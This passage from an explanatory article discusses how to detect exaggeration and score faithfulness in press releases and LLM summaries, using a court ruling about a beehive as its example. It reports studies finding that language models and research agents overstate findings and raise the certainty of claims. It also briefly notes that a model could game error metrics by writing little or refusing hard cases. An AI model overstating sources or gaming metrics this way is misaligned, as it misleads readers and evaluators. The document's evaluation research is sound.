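Automatic detection of exaggeration uses the same idea as the manual studies. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, take the sentence that states the main finding in the release and the corresponding sentence in the paper's abstract. Each gets a level:

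| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | Wine does not affect cancer risk. |
| 1 | Correlation | Wine is linked to cancer. |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Wine might increase cancer risk. |
| 3 | Direct cause | Wine increases cancer risk. |

A release exaggerates when its level is higher than the abstract's, downplays when it is lower, and matches when the two are equal. By this rule, experts' labels for 663 pairs gave 144 exaggerations, 113 cases of downplaying and 406 matches.

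A model that labelled the two sentences separately and then compared the levels did better than one that judged the pair directly. Its best F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was 0.61. It performed worst on direct causal claims, which are also the most likely to mislead.

The four levels don't quite match the differences readers notice. Earlier research, used by Bratton and colleagues for their 2014–15 comparison, found that readers don't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to", but do rank "can cause" above both. Wright and Augenstein put "can" on the same level as "might". Under their rule, a change from "linked to" to "might" therefore counts as exaggeration, though many readers would see no difference, while a change from "might" to "can" doesn't count.

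Reports can also change a claim in ways other than its causal strength. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had annotators compare 800 findings in papers with versions in news stories or tweets. The news version was more general than the paper in 42.5% of cases and more certain in 33%. One report turned a finding about fathers and adolescents into one about "parents" and "kids". These rates may be too high, because annotators rated the certainty of the two versions separately and often disagreed, so two equally certain sentences could get different labels.

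Some words can help an annotator spot a possible problem. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific claims, found that words such as "will" and "fully" became more common as overstatement increased, while "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common.

All these methods need two versions of the same claim to compare. They can detect that a release has turned "this tenant" into "tenants", but they can't check the sentence about the number of beekeepers, because the judgment has no counterpart to it.

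### When a language model writes the summary

Language models also broaden claims. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted how often a summary dropped a limit on who or what a result applies to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and GPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary makes a result from one trial seem to apply to coffee drinkers in general.

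For 100 medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for doctors. Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some of the broad conclusions may have been justified. All ten models are now old.

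Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*. An LLM judge then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which.

| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
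| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Gemini usually made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 more often made them sound less certain. The judge found a change in 23.9% of news sentences that people wrote about the same findings, though those people had not been given the models' instructions. Telling five smaller models to preserve meaning and certainty and not to invent anything reduced the rate of changes from 64.3% to 41.9%.

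A press office might also use an AI agent to find background material. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested such agents on research questions that require many sources. For each conclusion in an agent's report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. The judge found a material overstatement in 23–32% of conclusions by two GPT-5.6 models, 45–54% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% by Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. Most of these overstated conclusions had some support, so a checker who stopped at the first supporting passage would probably have accepted them. A checker should also look for evidence that limits the added statement.

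### Two questions for the annotator

Once an annotator has labelled a statement as a true addition, two further questions help to decide whether it misleads.

An annotator can test whether an addition leads readers to believe something about the source that the source does not support. The annotator covers the added sentence, writes down what the court decided, for whom and why, then uncovers the sentence and sees whether the answers change. A change is not always bad. The definition of an appeal on points of law may help a reader realise that the federal court did not re-examine the facts. But after reading the sentence about rented homes, a reader may wrongly think that the ruling covers every tenant.

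Readers of a press release about a judgment are less likely to mistake an added statement for the court's reasoning if the release attributes it to someone else, as in "According to the city's register, the number of beekeepers has doubled." This is especially true if the release adds that the court did not consider the figure. But an attributed statement can still mislead. "According to the local hospital, bee stings doubled" suggests that the hive was to blame. The press officer should delete that sentence or say that the judgment makes no finding about the stings.

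Experts may be poor at guessing what other readers will conclude. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople and scientists interpret general statements such as "parental warmth is protective" differently, so scientists may encourage overgeneralisation without realising it. The language models in the study rated such statements higher than either group did, so an LLM judge isn't a safe substitute for readers.

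For an important release, it may be worth testing the wording on readers. Twenty people could read the release with the beekeeper sentence and another twenty without it, and each could then explain why the tenant won. If nine people in the first group mention the popularity of beekeeping and nobody in the second does, the sentence is misleading in that position, even if the lawyer who checked it thought it was clear.

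Annotators also need to agree on which part of the source to compare with. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually read a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, at least in some fields, so a release can match the abstract and still go further than the discussion. Papers can also overstate their own results. In the 2014–15 sample, about 40% of the papers based on correlations made causal claims. A release that repeats such a claim is faithful to the paper but may mislead readers about the evidence.

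### Framing as part of the job

Press officers can fairly reply that releases are meant to include some framing, because people want to know what a study or ruling means for them. Some press officers and journalists told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes have a duty to add advice. For instance, if a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, they would warn readers not to eat too much of it. The coding rules were meant to catch advice to eat more chocolate, but they also counted this warning as exaggeration if the paper didn't contain it. This may be why the results for advice changed so much between the two studies.

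The reply is a good reason not to penalise every addition that changes emphasis, but it doesn't justify giving readers a false idea of what the source says. The trial suggests that press offices can avoid this without losing coverage. The chocolate warning passes the first question if readers understand that it is general health advice. It fails if they think the study tested how much chocolate is safe, and adding "doctors generally advise" would help.

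Annotators can disagree even when the questions are careful. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.2 on whether a claim was causal and on which version was more general. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was about 0.25. Annotators of court releases may disagree just as often. Suppose a release says that the ruling depends on an unusual lease and, three sentences later, that more than half of households rent. One annotator may think the release makes the ruling's limit clear enough, while another expects journalists to quote only the sentence about renters. As with other unresolved labels, the record should show both views and the kind of reader each annotator had in mind.

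## Combining the labels into a score and reporting it

After labeling every sentence, a scorer combines the labels into a result, and which release scores higher can depend on the rule used. Suppose a release has n sentences, of which s are supported, t are true additions, c are contradictions and f are fabrications. Release A has s = 6 and t = 4, and Release B has s = 8, c = 1 and f = 1.

| Rule | Formula | Release A | Release B | Better release |
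|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported by the source | s/n | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Share contradicted or fabricated | (c + f)/n | 0 | 0.2 | A |
| Share confirmed by the source or outside evidence | (s + t)/n | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Every sentence supported by the source | s = n | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Every sentence confirmed by either | s + t = n | Passes | Fails | A |

Release B wins only when the score is the share of sentences that the source supports.

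In this example, the share of errors and the share of confirmed sentences add up to one, because every sentence has a definite label. An unresolved sentence counts toward neither share, so the total falls below one. If the press office is still looking for the city's register, Release A has no known errors, but its confirmed share drops to 0.9.

Longer releases are more likely to fail the last test. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of being confirmed, a release of ten sentences passes 82% of the time and one of thirty sentences passes 55% of the time. The share of errors, however, can fall as a release gets longer. Adding ten supported sentences to Release B would halve its share of errors to 0.1 without removing the wrong date or the made-up quotation. A scorer should therefore report the number of errors as well as the share.

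With several annotators, the scorer also has to merge their labels. The original evaluation of *FaithBench* took the worst label any annotator gave a summary, and counted "benign" summaries as consistent and "questionable" ones as hallucinated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) took the most severe label that a majority supported, and left out benign and questionable summaries. Its labels for 750 summaries are 203 consistent, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 396 unwanted. The share of hallucinated summaries is 53% if only the unwanted ones count, 62% with the questionable ones and 73% with the benign ones too. Leaving out both middle groups gives 66%.

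### One label for a whole summary

Many datasets give each summary a single label, "faithful" or "unfaithful", and assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether the labels follow this strict rule, using five small or medium-sized open-weight models as judges and four benchmarks:

1. Each judge labels every sentence of a summary 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful).
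2. The study combines these labels in two ways. The lowest label represents the strict rule, and the average gives partial credit.
3. It calculates how well each version correlates with the label for the whole summary.

If annotators followed the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the lowest label would match theirs perfectly and the average would not. So if the average matches at least as well, the annotators probably weren't following the strict rule. But the judge's mistakes can produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence changes the lowest label from 1 to 0, while the average of ten labels falls by only 0.1. The study therefore calculates how many mistakes a judge can make on each benchmark before the comparison becomes uninformative.

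The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge. The last column comes from a manual review of summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence.

| Benchmark | Lowest label | Average | Judges for which the average matched better | Flagged sentences that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
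| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

The study concludes that people's labels for whole summaries behave more like an average than like the strict rule. It found the same pattern within sentences when a model split them into smaller claims. For all five judges on both datasets tested, the average of the claim labels matched people's sentence labels better than the lowest claim label did.

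The manual review is good evidence that summaries labelled "faithful" often contain unsupported sentences. The evidence that annotators were averaging is weaker. HaluEval, which has the clearest result, has no human judgments of these summaries. Its creators assumed that the reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones. Some of the AggreFact labels come from datasets where annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark counted any summary with a marked error as unfaithful. If annotators missed the errors in a summary, it was labelled faithful even though nobody had averaged.

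The judges' error rates may also be too high for the comparison on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit is 17.5%. The paper states that the confidence intervals for all the judges lie below the limits, but its table gives upper ends of 22% to 26% on this benchmark.

Added details that are true could also explain part of the result, because the reviewers and the judges, following a strict prompt, both counted them as errors. In one confirmed error, a summary calls a disease a "rare autosomal recessive disorder", but the source never says it is rare. The study didn't check outside evidence, though a medical reference could probably settle the question. An annotator who accepted that sentence may have known it was true. Other errors were real mistakes, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points clear when the article says the manager is six games away from the title.

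### Agreement with human labels

A metric can agree with human labels for whole summaries and still score additions incorrectly. This matters because researchers often choose a metric for that agreement. Suppose an annotator skims the two releases about the beehive and labels both "faithful", because most of each release matches the judgment. A source-only metric with a pass mark of 0.5 agrees with both labels, since the releases score 0.6 and 0.8. But it counts four accurate explanations as errors and ranks Release B first, despite its made-up quotation. A better metric that failed Release B for that quotation would agree with the annotator less often.

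Agreement with human labels also doesn't show how well a judge handles additions if the test leaves them out. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which shows an LLM judge other summaries of the same article along with people's labels for them. On *FaithBench*, the judge o3-mini correctly classified 87% of consistent summaries and 81% of unwanted ones. Those figures exclude the 84 benign summaries, which are the closest in the dataset to true additions. The judge labeled 50 of them consistent and 34 inconsistent. When "benign" was also an option, it chose that label for only 10 of the 84.

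A press office choosing a metric for court releases would need test sentences that people have labelled as true additions, and the metric's accuracy on those sentences alone. If they made up only a tenth of the test, a metric could get all of them wrong and still be 90% accurate overall.

### When only the source should count

Source-only scoring is the right choice when models are instructed not to add information. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, runs a public leaderboard for which it has language models summarise more than 7,700 articles. It instructs them to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything and not to use their internal knowledge. Adding the year of an election breaks these instructions, even if the year is correct.

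Sometimes every claim in a summary must be traceable to the source. A lawyer using a summary to find passages in a 60-page judgment gains nothing from an added sentence about beekeepers, and may waste time looking for the paragraph it came from. Every claim must also be traceable when the writer has seen only the source, because any hearing date the writer added would be a guess.

The third reason is the time that checking takes. If each summary on Vectara's leaderboard contained two additions and a person needed four minutes to check each addition, checking a single model's summaries would take more than 1,000 hours. A scorer with less time could run a source-only metric on everything and check a random sample of the sentences it flags. If 40 of 100 sampled sentences turned out to be true additions, the share of true additions among all flagged sentences would probably be between 30% and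 50%. That range is precise enough to show that the metric's score is a poor estimate of the error rate.

### When true additions need their own count

When a task invites explanation, source-only scoring penalises writers for following the instructions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the prompt for summaries of research papers invites definitions and analogies that the paper may not contain. The prompts for the other four datasets forbid outside information, so a source-only score means different things across the study's datasets.

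As a compromise, the study's human raters checked each claim against the source first, but could use outside references for widely accepted knowledge that the source takes for granted. This rule would allow Release A's definition of an appeal on points of law, but not the emergency order, the beekeeper figure or the date of the hearing. Release A would score 0.7, still below Release B. The rule suits summaries that need definitions, but it is too narrow for press releases, where much of the useful background is about the particular case.

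Accepting true additions could let writers pad their summaries. A release with one sentence about the judgment and thirty accurate sentences about an unrelated topic would have a confirmed share of 1.0. This is a good reason to count true additions separately instead of giving credit for them, and to measure whether the summary covers the main points of the source.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* takes this approach in its test of answers to questions about images. For each question, people list the facts that a good answer must contain and others that are relevant but optional. An LLM judge then gives separate verdicts on whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An accurate extra detail can pass, unlike in the leaderboard's test of answers based on a document.

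| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The combined results are close, but Gemini included the essential facts more often and GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often. Someone choosing a model to draft court releases might care more about contradictions, but couldn't tell from the last column which model to prefer. The weighted average in *PlainQAFact* has a similar drawback, because the same score can come from poor restatements or poor explanations.

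### Writing the policy down first

The scorer should choose the policy before seeing any scores. Someone who already knows how the two releases score could make either one win by picking a rule from the first table.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every evaluation depends on three choices, which researchers often leave unstated. They imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is wrong if the passage is the standard, and right if the real world is. For the beehive releases, the three choices might look like this:

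| Choice | Possible policy |
|---|---|
| What counts as true (the reference world) | The judgment, the docket, the statute and the city's register |
| What the writer can see (the view) | The same documents |
| Which evidence wins in a conflict (the conflict policy) | The judgment for what the court decided, and the docket for dates |

The conflict policy covers cases such as the press office correcting a misprinted date in the judgment. Without the policy, one scorer might count the correction as a contradiction and another might accept it.

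The paper labels each claim true, false or unknown, and counts only false claims as hallucinations. This way, writers don't lose marks just because a scorer couldn't find a record. However, a writer could avoid penalties by inventing quotations that nobody can check, such as the remark about "a triumph for nature". A press office can therefore reasonably count a quotation as a fabrication if the writer can't supply a record of it.

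The summarizing model's instructions have to match the scoring policy. If the scorer accepts background from the docket, the prompt should allow it and the model should receive the docket. If the model adds something true that its instructions prohibit, the scorer should record it as a failure to follow instructions, not as a false statement.

### What to report

The invented results below are for 50 judgments. A model wrote one set of releases and the court wrote the other. Annotators labelled both sets without knowing who had written them.

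| Item | Model's releases | Court's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain legal terms and add useful background | The press office's usual guidelines |
| Evidence allowed | Judgment, docket, statutes, public registers | The same |
| Releases | 50 | 50 |
| Sentences | 600 | 1,000 |
| Supported | 498 (83%) | 760 (76%) |
| True additions | 48 (8%) | 210 (21%) |
| True additions that mislead | 6 | 10 |
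| Contradictions | 12 (2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Fabrications | 30 (5%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Unresolved | 12 (2%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Agreement on true additions | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The row for true additions includes the misleading ones.

If source support were the only result reported, the model would score higher than the court, 83% to 76%. But the model made 42 errors in 600 sentences, while the court made 5 in 1,000. Unresolved sentences can't reverse this, because even if all of them turned out to be errors, the model's error rate would be 9% and the court's 3%. Reporting the lowest and highest possible error rates is more honest than counting unresolved sentences as true or false without saying so.

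The court's column gives readers something to compare the model with. If the court's own releases scored 76% on a metric, a model's score of 83% would be a poor reason to replace the press office. The human releases should go through the same process as the others, as in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, where the raters didn't know that a person had written one of the six summaries.

Vectara also reports the share of articles each model summarises and the average length of its summaries. Both figures would be useful here, because a model could avoid errors by writing very little or refusing difficult cases.

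The number of releases matters more than the number of sentences, because errors tend to cluster within releases. If all 30 fabrications came from three releases, a different sample of 50 judgments might contain none. *Averaging Bias* accounts for this when estimating the judges' error rates by drawing whole summaries at random from the sample 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies. The same method would give a confidence interval for each rate in the table. Even if a scorer found no fabrications in a sample of 14 releases, as many as 19% of all releases could contain one.

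A report of annotator agreement should also state how many annotators the researchers excluded and why. The raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* agreed well on faithfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.78 depending on the dataset. But only 167 of 787 candidates had passed the qualifying test, which required them to score summaries much as experts did, and the researchers later excluded raters who drifted too far from the others. Such checks keep out careless raters, but they can also remove people with a defensible view of what counts as an error.
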